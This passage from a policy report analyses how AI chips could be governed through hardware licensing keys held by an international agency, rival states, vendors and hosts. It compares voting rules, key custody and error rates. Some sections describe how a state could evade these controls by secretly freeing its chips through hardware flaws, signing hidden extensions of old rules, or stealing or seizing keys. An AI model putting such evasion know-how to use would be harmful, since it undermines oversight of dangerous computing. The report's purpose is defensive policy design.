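An agency earns nothing from the chips it licenses, so it has no sales or tariff revenue to protect. Belfield's agency would still have a conflict of interest, though a weaker one, because it would promote AI as well as police it. The US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress split it up in 1974, after critics complained that promotion came first. Belfield has good reason to combine the roles, because access to a technology gives countries an incentive to accept inspections.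 By Belfield's count, 178 of the UN's 193 members belong to the IAEA. An agency could keep this incentive and still have a separate department sign the licenses.

An agency can also monitor many sites at once. Scher and colleagues note that the IAEA monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities, using over 1,400 cameras and more than 23,000 seals. It even inspects facilities in Taiwan, which isn't a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, through an arrangement with the United States, and Scher and colleagues suggest something similar for AI.

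The other attraction of an international agency is equal treatment. Under published criteria, a Brazilian cloud company would face the same test as an American one, which it doesn't under the American export rule of November 2026. However, the IAEA doesn't treat every country equally, because the five nuclear powers that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognizes accept inspections only voluntarily. A similar exception for the leading AI powers would leave out most of the world's AI computing.

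Membership may be a bigger problem. Belfield thinks an agency of American allies is more likely than one that includes China, because of general hostility, Chinese objections to the chip export controls, and fear of espionage. An agency of allies could not enforce an agreement with China, which would see the agency's vote as little different from the exporting state's.

### Intelligence, blocs and delay

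An international agency has no intelligence service of its own, so it depends on its members to tell it where to look. Before the 1991 Gulf War, the IAEA inspected Iraq's declared sites but missed a secret weapons program. In February 1993, American satellite photographs helped persuade the IAEA's board to demand access to two more sites in North Korea. North Korea refused, and the next month it announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A hosting state could reasonably worry that such an agency would refuse licenses based on claims from the country with the best satellites.

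An agency can check the evidence governments give it. In March 2003 the IAEA told the Security Council that documents supposedly showing an Iraqi attempt to buy uranium from Niger were not authentic, though the American and British governments had made similar allegations. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China would each keep their own verification efforts, so the technical body could compare evidence from two rivals. That seems safer than relying on one, as long as the body's officials can reject a tip without losing their jobs. In 2002 the United States led a successful campaign to remove the head of the chemical weapons agency, which suggests that officials might not feel free to reject one.

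Bloc voting is mainly an objection to having a board vote on licenses. In January 2006 the American ambassador in Delhi said publicly that a nuclear cooperation deal with India would fail in Congress if India didn't vote against Iran at the IAEA. India voted against Iran the next month. It may have done so anyway, but a board that licensed chips would give governments many more votes to trade. Officials who licensed chips by applying criteria would have no votes to trade, though governments could still bargain over the criteria.

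The Iranian case was also slow. An exile group revealed Iran's secret nuclear sites in August 2002, and the board didn't find Iran in noncompliance until September 2005. Over those three years, officials with standing orders to keep signing would have renewed a weekly license about 160 times. By contrast, 10,000 missing chips could finish a large training run in about a month.

A treaty can set deadlines, such as the 12-hour and 96-hour rules, and it can let officials act before the board votes. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, the head of the technical body can tighten training limits immediately if waiting would be dangerous, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it. The same rule would work for licenses. Officials could refuse a license to a suspicious operator for 30 days, which would stop most of a month-long training run, and the board would then have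 to decide.

The agency itself might take much longer to build. Belfield expects an AI agency to grow gradually out of cooperation between national AI safety institutes, and points out that the IAEA did not settle its model inspection agreement until the early 1970s, about 13 years after it began. On that timetable, an agency founded in 2027 would have its standard inspections ready around 2040, several years after licensed chips could be widespread.

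### Where the agency would keep its key

The agency would have to keep its private key on some state's territory. The IAEA is in Vienna and the chemical weapons agency is in The Hague. Austria and the Netherlands have promised by treaty not to enter the premises without permission, but a host government that wanted the key badly enough could break such a promise. It could then license its own chips in secret, or shut the office and let everyone's licenses run out.

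Other governments might also try to steal the agency's key. In April 2018, Dutch officials caught four Russian intelligence officers outside the chemical weapons agency's headquarters with equipment for breaking into its Wi-Fi. The agency voting on chip licenses would therefore need to keep its key in devices with no internet connection.

The internet's address system ultimately relies on a similar key to verify the records that direct users to websites. ICANN, which manages the key, keeps copies at two secure sites. It uses each copy only in a recorded ceremony with at least three of that site's seven volunteer key holders, who come from several countries. This makes it hard for an employee to misuse the key, but it would not reassure a government that distrusts Washington, because both sites are in the United States.

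An agency could instead split its key among its own offices in five countries, so that any three offices could sign. A host that seized one office would get a share that is useless on its own. Three hosts would have to act together to forge licenses or stop them. Agency staff would hold the shares, so the host governments would not have votes in normal times. To issue a weekly license for every chip, the offices would have to sign automatically, so an attacker might try to corrupt the register they rely on instead of stealing the key.

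Location matters less for delivering a license than for delivering nuclear fuel. The IAEA's fuel bank is in Kazakhstan, which is landlocked, so the agency had to negotiate transit agreements with Russia and China. A license is a small file that any of the offices could send.

### Diplomacy in late 2026

No government appears to have publicly backed an international agency with the power to license chips. The nearest thing is a September 2026 statement in which the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of the most advanced AI and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). Oversight could mean anything from publishing reports to approving training runs.

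The UN Security Council discussed AI the next day, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke. The Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust* responded that AI arms control will fail unless states can check each other's commitments. In November, Martin and Kelly (2026) argued in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that outsiders can verify and independently audit limits on AI development. An agency could do both the verification and the auditing without controlling any chips.

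Britain is making the most visible effort to reach a global AI agreement. In September, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) relayed a Politico report that the prime minister wanted to use Britain's presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, to broker one. On November 30, Burnham called for a "Manchester Compact", according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). Under the compact, people should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers should be open about risks and report incidents, independent experts should check how developers manage those risks, and AI should serve the public good and stay out of the hands of bad actors. The announcement doesn't mention a new agency or licenses.

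Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) explains that Britain is putting an international compact ahead of its own AI law. Progress may be slow. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of Politico's reporting, describes American reservations, Chinese ambitions and pressure from technology companies as obstacles. The G20 works by consensus, so either Washington or Beijing could block the compact. In September 2025 an American official told the Security Council that the United States rejected all attempts by international bodies to take central control of AI, and a licensing agency would clearly be such an attempt.

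Britain's AI Security Institute plans to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. If governments adopted them, a criteria-based agency could use them as a starting point. Governments would still need to write a treaty, hire inspectors and persuade the chip vendors to accept the agency's key.

### Rating the two designs

A criteria-based agency that is the only approver rates high on verification strength if the United States and China both belong and inspectors can visit the chips. Without China, it would rate very low for the agreement that matters most. The agency has little reason to license a violator, and it would know of every license it had properly issued. Since the criteria are public, other states could check its decisions against its inspection records. The agency rates low to moderate on sovereignty. The host can't keep its chips running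 alone, but it knows what it must do to keep them running, and no rival can cut it off simply by voting against it.

A board's rating depends on whether a vote is needed to renew licenses or to stop them. If licenses lapse unless most members approve them, verification strength is high against a state with few allies, but sovereignty is very low, because a hostile bloc or a missed meeting could idle a country's data centers. If officials keep renewing licenses until three-quarters of the board objects, sovereignty rises to moderate, or higher for a state with reliable allies. Verification strength drops to low, because those allies could protect a violator even after inspectors had caught it.

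## What voting rule would work if several rival states each held a key?

An international agency that licenses chips would take years to build, and the United States has already rejected central control of AI by international bodies. Instead, rival states could each hold a key, and the chips would count the signatures. No government would have to trust a neutral body with the only key, and nobody could take over the system by seizing one office. But each government would have to accept a voting rule it couldn't change alone for chips that its own companies and hospitals use every day.

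### Votes over training runs

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) suggests that governments could control the largest uses of computing through digital "votes" and "vetoes". Chips would start a big training run only after all the required parties, which might be regulators, independent auditors or an international body, had signed it. The paper calls the idea speculative and says that perhaps only extreme scenarios would justify it.

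They compare it to permissive action links, the multi-person locks on nuclear weapons. The comparison suits a training run better than a weekly license, because developers start large runs only occasionally and a refusal doesn't stop anything already running. But it is a poor guide to rivalry between states, because the people who can unlock an American weapon all answer to the same president, so they don't have to agree on policy.

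Sastry and colleagues also see a danger in vetoes. A veto stops any one actor from taking a step with enormous consequences for everyone else, but it gives each holder enormous power over technical progress. They note that well-meant rules giving many groups a veto have sometimes blocked the goals they were supposed to advance.

Voters also need to know what they are voting on. A Chinese official who had to sign for an American training run would want to know its purpose, which American officials might well keep secret. Sastry and colleagues hope that zero-knowledge proofs could help. These cryptographic proofs show that a statement is true, for example that a run stays below some limit, without revealing anything else about the run. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies*, warn that such proofs still require a great deal of computation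 for AI. A flexHEG's processor could confirm simple facts with less computation, if both governments trusted the hardware.

In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) extends shared control from single runs to continuing permission. A "governor" would license a limited amount of training or use at a time. Aguirre adds in a footnote that chips could require signed messages from "N of M" governors, but doesn't suggest a value for N or a list of governors. In another footnote, he makes the company that sells the chips the default governor.

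Most later treaty proposals leave the same gap. Six of the eight that Koopmanschap and Barten survey include a kill switch, offline licensing or official approval before training. Their survey covers only technical feasibility, so it doesn't compare who would decide under each proposal.

### Votes on licenses and votes on rules

The three-part flexHEG report of April 2025 goes furthest in answering this question. It involves two easily confused kinds of vote. A license vote decides whether a chip may run or a particular training run may go ahead, while a rule vote decides what all the chips will allow, such as a new limit on the size of training runs.

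Petrie and colleagues don't choose between requiring one government's signature, a majority and unanimity to approve a license. Aarne and Petrie analyze voting in detail, but for votes on rules, not licenses.

| | License | New rule |
|---|---|---|
| What the vote decides | Whether a chip or a training run may go ahead | What every chip will allow |
| How often it happens | As often as every week | Perhaps every three months |
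| What happens if too few states sign | The chip or run stops | The old rule stays until it expires |
| Who decides in practice if all must sign | The most cautious state | Usually the most risk-tolerant state |

The last row can mislead anyone who applies the analysis of rules to licenses. A license permits something, so requiring unanimity lets the most cautious state block it, whereas a new safety rule usually restricts something, so the least cautious state can block it.

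Aarne and Petrie's findings about blackmail and secret signatures also apply to licenses. Under the flexHEG proposal, a rule expires unless enough states extend it. Extending a rule is almost the same as renewing a license, because in both cases the chips stop if the signatures don't arrive.

The states that sign licenses could also decide how soon a rule that everyone has approved takes effect. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* proposes that each license name the oldest version of the rules that a chip may use, so a chip with an older version would have to update before the license worked. The simplest hardware, Petrie's off-switch circuits, can't apply rules, so only the license vote would exist. Petrie leaves approval by several independent bodies to future work.

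### How a new rule would pass

Aarne and Petrie start with an arrangement that they consider simple and probably workable:

1. During assembly, the manufacturer stores the public keys of a few approvers in each chip's supervising processor. The approvers are major states or groups of states.
2. A new rule arrives as a firmware update, which the chip accepts only if every approver has signed it.
3. The update specifies its own lifetime, for example three months, and a clock on the device keeps track. Early versions might last only a month so that the approvers can fix bugs quickly.
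4. When the lifetime runs out, the chip locks, or falls back to a baseline ruleset if it has one.
5. Some fraction of the approvers, such as a majority, can extend the current rule.

The time limit forces owners to install updates. If updates were voluntary, a state could wait until its rivals had installed a stricter rule and then be the only one still able to break it. Having owners report which version they were using would not prevent this if chips allowed a return to older versions, because an owner could report the new one and then switch back.

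The extension in step 5 is a safeguard for step 2. Without it, a failed negotiation would lock every governed chip when the current rule expired.

Suppose there is no limit on training yet. One approver wants a cap of 10<sup>24</sup> operations, another wants 10<sup>25</sup>, and the most risk-tolerant will accept nothing below 10<sup>26</sup>. The only cap all three might sign is 10<sup>26</sup>. If a fourth approver joins and insists on 10<sup>27</sup>, the cap becomes ten times looser. This is why Aarne and Petrie say the most risk-tolerant approver dominates, and that a larger group will generally contain a more risk-tolerant one. A larger group would also take longer to agree, which is a problem when the technology changes quickly.

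But the result depends on which rule is already in force. If there is already a cap of 10<sup>24</sup>, raising it also takes every signature, so this time the most cautious approver can refuse. Unanimity favors the existing rule, so governments would have good reason to bargain hardest over the first one.

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests a voting rule that could reduce deadlock. Changes to the whole system might need a supermajority, while a smaller majority could adjust a number within a range the states had already approved. For instance, the states could agree that the cap must lie between 10<sup>24</sup> and 10<sup>26</sup> and let a majority move it as evidence came in.

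### Why large states would insist on enough votes to block

The main alternative to unanimity is a k-of-n rule. Aarne and Petrie allow for states with different numbers of votes, and think that even some multinational companies might have enough leverage to negotiate one. A state is safe from being outvoted only if it holds at least n − k + 1 votes, the size of a blocking group. (Aarne and Petrie write n − k, which is one too few.)

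A state without that many votes would have to worry about what the others might agree on. They could slow down a type of chip used mainly by that state and present the rule as a neutral safety measure. They could also press a leading AI developer to share its technology. With licenses, they wouldn't need a neutral-sounding rule, because they could refuse to sign for that state's chips.

Aarne and Petrie therefore expect major states to demand a veto in practice, whatever the rule is called. The United States has no formal veto at the International Monetary Fund, but it has about 16.5% of the votes and the most important decisions need 85%, so none can pass without US support. In December 2010 the fund's governors approved a reform that gave more weight to countries such as China, but it couldn't take effect until the US Congress accepted it five years later. The fund carried on under its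 old rules in the meantime, which a chip couldn't do if its rules had expired.

Giving two great powers enough votes to block can also make everyone else's votes worthless. Suppose there are ten votes and a rule needs seven to pass. The United States and China have four each, and all other countries share two. No rule can pass without both great powers, because if either votes no, only six votes remain. But the two together have eight, so they never need anyone else's votes.

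Aarne and Petrie suggest that smaller states could be given a reason to join by letting them act together as one approver. If approval had to be unanimous, their shared signature would count as much as that of the United States, even on rules for American clusters.

Aarne and Petrie don't say how the smaller states would decide when to sign. If 30 countries split the key so that any 20 could use it, 11 of them could block a new rule for the whole world. A great power could try to win over any 11 instead of using its own veto and taking the blame.

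There is a reasonable argument for letting a supermajority overrule a major state, since this could check a country gaining too much power through AI. Aarne and Petrie think states might accept this if they were unsure which of them would be in the minority. That seems more plausible for middle powers than for the United States and China, which can already guess that the others would want to restrain them.

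### How two blocs could pressure a third

A majority rule for extensions is a risky compromise when there are only three approvers. Suppose the approvers are the United States, China and a coalition of other countries, an extension needs two signatures, and the current rule expires on June 30.

In May, China and the coalition announce that they won't extend the chip licenses unless American companies share their best models. The United States can't extend the licenses with its signature alone, so if it refuses, the chips lock on July 1. Any other pair could do the same. For example, the United States and the coalition could demand that China open its military data centers.

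Carrying out the threat would also hurt the bloc that made it, because the chips lock in all three blocs. The threat would be most convincing against the country with the most to lose, which is currently the United States because it has most of the world's AI computing power.

This protection disappears if the states vote on licenses for individual chips. China and the coalition could sign for each other's data centers and refuse to sign for American ones, so they would lose much less by carrying out their threat. A two-of-three rule is therefore more dangerous for licenses than for the rule extensions that Aarne and Petrie analyze. One remedy would be a single license covering all registered chips, so that a state could stop its rivals' chips only by stopping its own. But the approvers could then no longer refuse a license to a particular stolen or missing chip.

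Aarne and Petrie mention that some people might welcome this leverage, because a group of states could use it to demand a fair share of AI's benefits or stricter safety measures. But a voting rule that allows such demands also allows extortion.

### Secret extensions of old rules

Letting any one approver extend the current rule would remove the blackmail problem, since no pair could stop the third from signing, but it would also make cheating easy. After evidence of a new danger, all three blocs might approve a stricter rule and install it where inspectors can see. One of them could then secretly sign an extension of the old rule for a few of its data centers. The chips there would have no way to detect that a newer rule existed. If each extension lasted three months, the bloc would need to sign only four times a year.

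The number of signatures needed for an extension determines how easy each kind of abuse is:

| Signatures needed to extend | Blocs that must refuse to lock the chips | Blocs that must cooperate to extend an old rule in secret |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 of 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 of 3 | 1 | 3 |

With three blocs, no threshold makes both abuses hard. More approvers would help. If five of nine had to sign an extension, either abuse would take five participants. But all nine would still have to agree on each new rule, so the most risk-tolerant of them would probably set a looser limit.

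Aarne and Petrie propose three remedies, which states could combine. One is to require more signatures for an extension, which brings back some of the risk of blackmail. Another is to have chips report which version of the rules they are running and block any return to an older one. A cheating state could avoid these reports for some chips by claiming those chips were missing.

The most ambitious remedy uses the same kind of signing device that could show a host had issued no secret licenses. After signing the stricter rule, the device would not extend the old rule past the changeover date. A second copy of the key would make the device ineffective for either purpose.

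A fixed end date might be simpler. The approvers could include in each rule they sign a date after which no extension counts. A secret extension would then work for perhaps six months instead of indefinitely, but the approvers would also have to resolve any honest deadlock by that date. The compulsory public log that could expose a host's secret licenses might also help, if chips rejected any extension not recorded in it.

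### The case for accepting vetoes

Aarne and Petrie also consider keeping the veto, which would let any one approver stop the whole industry. Advanced AI might affect everyone's survival, so on this view it is fair that nobody develops it without the consent of all the major parties.

Giving each state a veto would be much easier to accept if a veto stopped only research. Aarne and Petrie suggest separating chips used to develop AI from chips used to run finished systems. The development chips would need the states' continuing agreement, while the others would have a permanent baseline ruleset that let them run finished systems but not train new models. A Chinese veto could then delay research at an American laboratory without shutting down the AI systems an American hospital uses. This depends on a working baseline ruleset, which early flexHEGs would probably lack.

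Even a veto limited to research could interfere with safety. Rule updates also fix security flaws, so a state that refused to sign anything until its demands were met would delay those fixes too. It might have a strong reason to refuse if it had found one of the flaws itself.

### When one state frees its own chips

The most serious objection to shared control is that a state could secretly discover a flaw that lets it switch off the restrictions on all its own chips, then refuse to sign any further rules or extensions. Its rivals would be stuck with restrictions that no longer affect the state blocking the changes.

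How much harm a cheating state can do depends on the voting rule. If extensions need every signature, it can lock its rivals' chips by refusing to sign and waiting for the current rule to expire, which would take at most three months in the example above. If one signature is enough, the rivals can keep their chips running, but only within the old limits, because lifting a limit requires a new rule, which the cheating state must sign. Similarly, the cheating state can stop all its rivals' chips if every state must sign a license, but has no power over them if any one state can sign.

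Aarne and Petrie warn that the other states might take drastic, destabilizing action to avoid falling behind. They think even the possibility could make binding rules unacceptable to many key states. If freeing chips meant breaking open each enclosure by hand, cheating would be slow and other states would have time to notice, but a software flaw could free a huge number of chips at once.

Such flaws are plausible. Ansari sees a cautionary history in SGX, Intel's technology for isolating sensitive programs inside its processors, because researchers repeatedly broke it with attacks such as Foreshadow and Plundervolt. A flexHEG would have an open design and probably more careful review, but governments would put far more effort into attacking it.

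### Agreements that only verify

States could agree not to give each other votes. In a verification-only agreement, chips would produce evidence of how they had been used, but nobody abroad could stop them. A state that found a violation would respond in other ways, such as dropping its own restrictions. Koopmanschap and Barten survey eight treaty proposals. Two of them, by Wasil and colleagues and by Baker and colleagues, include inspections or technical verification but no kill switches or licensing.

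Aarne and Petrie think this would probably be more stable than binding rules, as long as the verification works. Their argument rests on a simple model of two rival states. Each state values keeping the agreement at 1 and values losing the race, or a catastrophe, at 0. If one state breaks the agreement, both start racing. Breaking it doesn't pay as long as

value of winning × chance of avoiding catastrophe × chance that the first to break wins < 1.

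They suggest that winning might be worth 1.5 times as much as keeping the agreement, and that a race might have a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe. Under those assumptions, the agreement is stable if the first state to break it has less than about a 74% chance of winning. The table shows the value of breaking the agreement relative to keeping it under different assumptions, so a number above 1 means that a state gains by breaking it.

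| Chance that the first to break wins | Winning worth 1.5, 10% risk of catastrophe | Winning worth 2, 10% risk | Winning worth 2, 33% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.68 | 0.90 | 0.67 |
| 60% | 0.81 | 1.08 | 0.80 |
| 90% | 1.22 | 1.62 | 1.21 |

If verification detects a violation quickly, the other state can start racing almost at once, so the first to break the agreement has little more than an even chance of winning. Under binding rules, a state that has secretly freed its chips could build a lead while its rival is still trying to remove the restrictions. The violator's chance of winning might then be much closer to the figure in the bottom row.

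(At a high enough risk of catastrophe, breaking the agreement never pays. Aarne and Petrie put this point at 1 divided by the value of winning, but their inequality gives 1 minus that fraction. If winning is worth 1.5, the threshold is a one-in-three risk, not two in three.)

The inputs are guesses, and the results are sensitive to them. The 10% figure draws on a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, in which the median answer for outcomes as bad as human extinction was at least 5%. A government might estimate the risk very differently. Aarne and Petrie also admit that a state would probably rather lose to a rival than suffer a nuclear war or lose control to AI. Including this preference in the model would make racing somewhat more tempting. The model is better evidence for the importance of fast detection than for any particular threshold.

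Verification also has a serious weakness. It leaves all the chips unrestricted, so if the agreement collapses, every state can immediately use its whole stock for work the agreement had banned. Binding rules would slow this down. They would also be better than verification if a violator could gain a decisive advantage within hours, before anyone could respond. In April 2025, Aarne and Petrie judged this not particularly plausible, but faster AI progress could make it more so.

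Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse put more weight on prevention. They argue that AI could cause harm so catastrophic that punishing violators afterwards would be useless, so an agreement has to prevent violations. They want a quorum of authorized parties, perhaps representatives to a body like the IAEA, to sign changes to the rules. Ammann also co-wrote the first part of the flexHEG report, so people who work on the same technology weigh the risks differently.

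The disagreement partly depends on who might cheat. A terrorist group doesn't care whether its violation ends a treaty, so deterrence won't work on it, but refusing it a license might. Between the great powers, the more basic problem seems to be that neither can tell whether the other is complying. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse cite an interview in which US Vice President JD Vance was asked about pausing AI development if the risks became intolerable. Vance said he didn't know, partly because China might not pause. Good verification would address that concern without giving China a vote over American chips.

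### Temporary commitments

Petrie and colleagues describe a middle option that they call binding commitments. A state or company would place its own chips under a rule for a fixed period and prove to others that it had done so. It couldn't remove the rule early, but it could leave at the end without anyone else's signature. Two rivals could make matching commitments and renew them well before they expired, so that a failure to renew would serve as a warning.

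The states could take turns committing a share of their chips. The United States might commit a tenth, then China a tenth, and so on, so that neither would lose much if the other stopped.

Short commitments would limit the damage from a state that secretly freed its own chips. If commitments lasted three months, its rivals would be bound by their own for at most three months after discovering the cheating, and the cheater couldn't extend or change them. But any state could leave openly at the end of each period. That makes the arrangement weaker than a permanent rule, though it may be closer to what rival governments would sign.

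### Rating the rules for rival states

The ratings below are for a system in which three rival states each hold one key. Chips need a license for all use in every row except the last two, where nobody abroad signs licenses.

| Rule | Verification strength between the rivals | Sovereignty of a state with a key |
|---|---|---|
| Any one state can license a chip | Very low | Very high |
| Two of the three must sign | Moderate to high | Low to moderate |
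| All three must sign | Very high, until someone breaks the hardware | Very low |
| Temporary commitments | Moderate to high while they last | High |
| Verification only | Moderate, or higher if detection is fast | Very high |

A one-signature rule would still be useful against smugglers and terrorists, as long as none of the three states protected them. A country without a key would need any one of the three to sign for it, which is safer than depending on a particular state. The two-signature rule is better than it looks for a state with a reliable ally, but worse than it looks for a state without one.

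States could set different voting rules for different kinds of work. A chip could need one state's signature for ordinary work and all three states' signatures for a very large training run, if its hardware can tell the two apart. A state that secretly removed the license requirement from its own chips could then block its rivals' next large models, but not the ordinary computing that their hospitals and banks depend on.

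## Would a quorum of vendor, exporter, host and agency be better than any one of them?

The flexHEG proposals mostly describe a quorum of states, but a quorum could also combine different kinds of approver. A vendor wants to sell chips, an exporting state may refuse licenses to win a trade dispute, a hosting state may license chips it claims to have lost, and an agency may be slow or lack evidence. These weaknesses differ, so it is reasonable to hope that the four would catch each other's mistakes.

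Published work describes the parts of such a quorum but doesn't seem to combine them. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* includes pseudocode in which a chip counts valid signatures on an update, ignores a second signature from the same approver, and could apply more complex rules. In the model by Chandra and colleagues, the voters are people affected by an AI agent, not vendors or governments. Each person spends a special currency for or against the agent. The model adds up the square roots of the contributions on each side and squares the total, which favors a side with many contributors. Five supporters who spend 4 each score 100, while a lone opponent who spends 36 scores 36.

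Researchers have measured voting power in bodies like the International Monetary Fund (IMF) for decades, but nobody appears to have done this for AI chip licenses. The error rates, power figures and test cases below are therefore this report's own calculations.

### Four approvers who make mistakes

Suppose the vendor, exporter, host and agency each have one vote and make mistakes independently. Each has a 10% chance of approving a chip it should refuse, and a 10% chance of refusing one that deserves a license. The 10% is only an illustration, since nobody knows the real rates.

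Under a three-of-four rule, a bad license is approved only if at least three approvers wrongly sign it. There are four possible groups of three, and the remaining approver has a 90% chance of getting it right, so the chance of exactly three mistakes is 4 × 0.1<sup>3</sup> × 0.9, or 0.36%. The chance of four mistakes is 0.1<sup>4</sup>, or 0.01%, which brings the total to 0.37%.

A good license fails if at least two approvers wrongly refuse. The chance of exactly two refusals is 6 × 0.1<sup>2</sup> × 0.9<sup>2</sup>, or 4.86%. Adding the 0.37% chance of three or four gives 5.2%. The other rules work the same way:

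| Rule | Wrongful issue | Wrongful refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 4 | 34.4% | 0.01% |
| 2 of 4 | 5.2% | 0.37% |
| 3 of 4 | 0.37% | 5.2% |
| 4 of 4 | 0.01% | 34.4% |

A single approver would have 10% in both columns. The two middle rules do better than that in both, while the other two each do much worse in one. Aarne and Petrie suggest that accepting a license from any one of several major states could limit abuse of power, because all of those states would have to refuse before anyone's chips stopped. With four such states, that is the top row of the table, where owners would have almost nothing to fear from refusals but a third of bad requests would get through.

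These rates apply to each decision, and licenses come up for renewal often. If the approvers judged every chip from scratch each week, an honest owner under the three-of-four rule could expect nearly three stoppages a year. A cheat would have about a 17.5% chance of getting at least one license in that time, though each license would last only a week. In practice, a government that refuses during a dispute one week is likely to refuse the next week too, so mistakes would probably persist, and stoppages would be rarer but longer.

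A quorum also helps with routine failures. If each approver were unreachable 1% of the time, independently of the others, a chip with one approver would miss 1% of its renewals. Requiring all four approvers would raise that to 3.9%, but requiring any three of the four would cut it to 0.06%.

### When the votes are not independent

Those figures depend heavily on the approvers being independent, and the vendor may not be. If it has to obey the exporting state, as Nvidia might have to obey the US government, the two act as one bloc with two votes. The chip can verify that two signatures came from different keys, but not that different people made the decisions.

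Under the three-of-four rule, a bad license now passes only if the bloc wrongly signs (10%) and the host, the agency or both do too (19%). The chance of that is 1.9%, about five times the earlier figure. A good license fails if the bloc refuses (10%), or if the bloc signs and the other two both refuse (0.9%). Good licenses therefore fail 10.9% of the time, slightly more often than with a single approver. The bloc also gains a veto, because the host and the agency can supply only two of the three required signatures.

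The host's vote isn't a neutral judgment either. A hosting state will nearly always sign for chips that it wants to run, whether or not they comply with the agreement. If it always signs, the other three decide by a two-of-three rule. The table shows what happens to the three-of-four rule under each assumption:

| Assumption | Wrongful issue | Wrongful refusal |
|---|---|---|
| All four independent | 0.37% | 5.2% |
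| Vendor obeys exporter | 1.9% | 10.9% |
| Host always signs | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| Vendor obeys exporter and host always signs | 10% | 10% |

In the last row, the quorum of four gives the same result as the exporting state deciding alone. If the exporter approves, the vendor, exporter and host provide the three signatures required, so the agency's isn't needed. If the exporter refuses, so does the vendor, and the host and agency have only two. A hosting state could therefore negotiate for years to get this quorum and be better protected against a stolen key, but no better protected against a refusal by Washington.

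Adding more voters from the same government wouldn't help. Aarne and Petrie mention that each state's votes could go to several independent representatives, but they expect states to make those representatives vote as a bloc.

Approvers can also make the same mistake without taking orders from anyone, for example if all four rely on the vendor's list of genuine chips. If forged entries led all four to approve the same 1% of bad requests, at least 1% of bad requests would get licenses even if the chip required all four signatures.

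### The Banzhaf index

The Banzhaf index measures how often a voter's choice decides the result. A voter is critical in a combination of signers if the license passes with that voter's signature but fails without it. A voter's index is the number of possible combinations in which that voter is critical, divided by the sum of these counts for all voters.

With the vendor and exporter acting as one bloc under the three-of-four rule, three combinations are enough to issue a license:

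| Who signs | Signatures | Who is critical |
|---|---|---|
| Bloc and host | 3 | Bloc, host |
| Bloc and agency | 3 | Bloc, agency |
| Bloc, host and agency | 4 | Bloc |

The bloc of vendor and exporter is critical three times, and the host and the agency once each, so their shares of power are 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5. If all four approvers were independent, each would have 1/4. Voting as a bloc therefore raises the combined share of the vendor and the exporter from 1/2 to 3/5.

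A member can have a vote but no power. *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system* (Petróczy, 2025) gives the example of Luxembourg, which had a vote in the Council of the European Communities from 1958 to 1972 but no influence on the outcome. Luxembourg had 1 of the 17 votes, and a decision needed 12. Its vote would have mattered only if the other five countries cast exactly 11 votes in favour, but they each had two or four votes, so their total in favour was always even.

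*Voting in the European Union* warns that the index measures potential power, not actual power. The index treats every combination as equally likely, but half of them are irrelevant if the host always signs for its own chips. It also can't distinguish the power to block from the power to approve. Under a two-of-four rule, the bloc's share would again be 3/5, but it could now issue a license alone and could no longer block one. A hosting state would care more about that change than about the bloc's share.

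The Coleman index, the share of possible vote combinations that produce a decision, does distinguish the two rules. With the bloc, three of the eight combinations result in a license under the three-of-four rule, and five do under the two-of-four rule.

Other indices account for links between voters. Guillermo Owen published one in 1977, and *Enriching the Felsenthal index with a priori unions for decision-making processes* (2025) develops another and applies it to the IMF. Such an index might suit a vendor that bargains alongside its government without simply obeying it. The paper notes that no single index is right for every purpose.

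### Giving the agency more weight

If the vendor's vote mostly duplicates the exporter's, it may be better to leave the vendor out of the quorum. Two rules for the remaining three approvers treat the agency differently from the exporter and host states.

Under an "agency and either state" rule, a license needs signatures from the agency and from either the exporter or the host. The agency can revoke it alone, and the two states can revoke it together. Under an "agency alone, or both states" rule, a license needs either the agency's signature or those of both states, so revoking it requires the agency and at least one state to refuse to sign.

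The hardware for these rules needn't be much more complicated. The agency could have two votes and each state one. Issuing a license would then take three votes under the first rule and two under the second. If the approvers each hold a share of one key, the agency gets two shares.

This gives the agency the same weight that the vendor and exporter had as a bloc, so the earlier figures apply. The agency has 3/5 of the power under both "agency and either state" and "agency alone, or both states". With the illustrative 10% error rates, the first rule wrongly issues a license 1.9% of the time and wrongly refuses one 10.9% of the time. The second rule reverses those figures. An ordinary two-of-three rule would make each kind of error 2.8% of the time.

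So favoring the agency requires a reason, such as better judgment or a much greater harm from one kind of mistake. If the agency's own error rate were 2%, "agency and either state" would approve 0.4% of bad requests and refuse 3.0% of good ones. The two-of-three rule would approve 1.4% of bad requests and refuse 1.4% of good ones. It would still make fewer mistakes in total, but would approve more than three times as many bad requests.

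*Owned Edits to a Shared Decision Rule* (2026), a loose parallel from software, tests ways for several parties to approve changes to an AI model they share. With a two-of-three majority, a harmful change passed because it hurt only the third party. When approval had to be unanimous and the data was noisy, a party that was wrong vetoed the correct fix in 32 of 200 trials. The conflicts went away when a veto counted only if an independent tester had rechecked the disputed cases.

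A rule that requires approval from either the agency alone or both states has a similar effect, since a state's refusal does nothing unless the agency also refuses. But an agency often couldn't recheck a claim about a secret data center the way a tester rechecks a data record.

### Three test cases

The cases below show how the rules handle deliberate abuse instead of random mistakes:

1. **Trade dispute.** The exporting state refuses licenses for a hosting state that has kept the agreement. The host and the agency sign, and the vendor does what the exporter wants. The chips should run.
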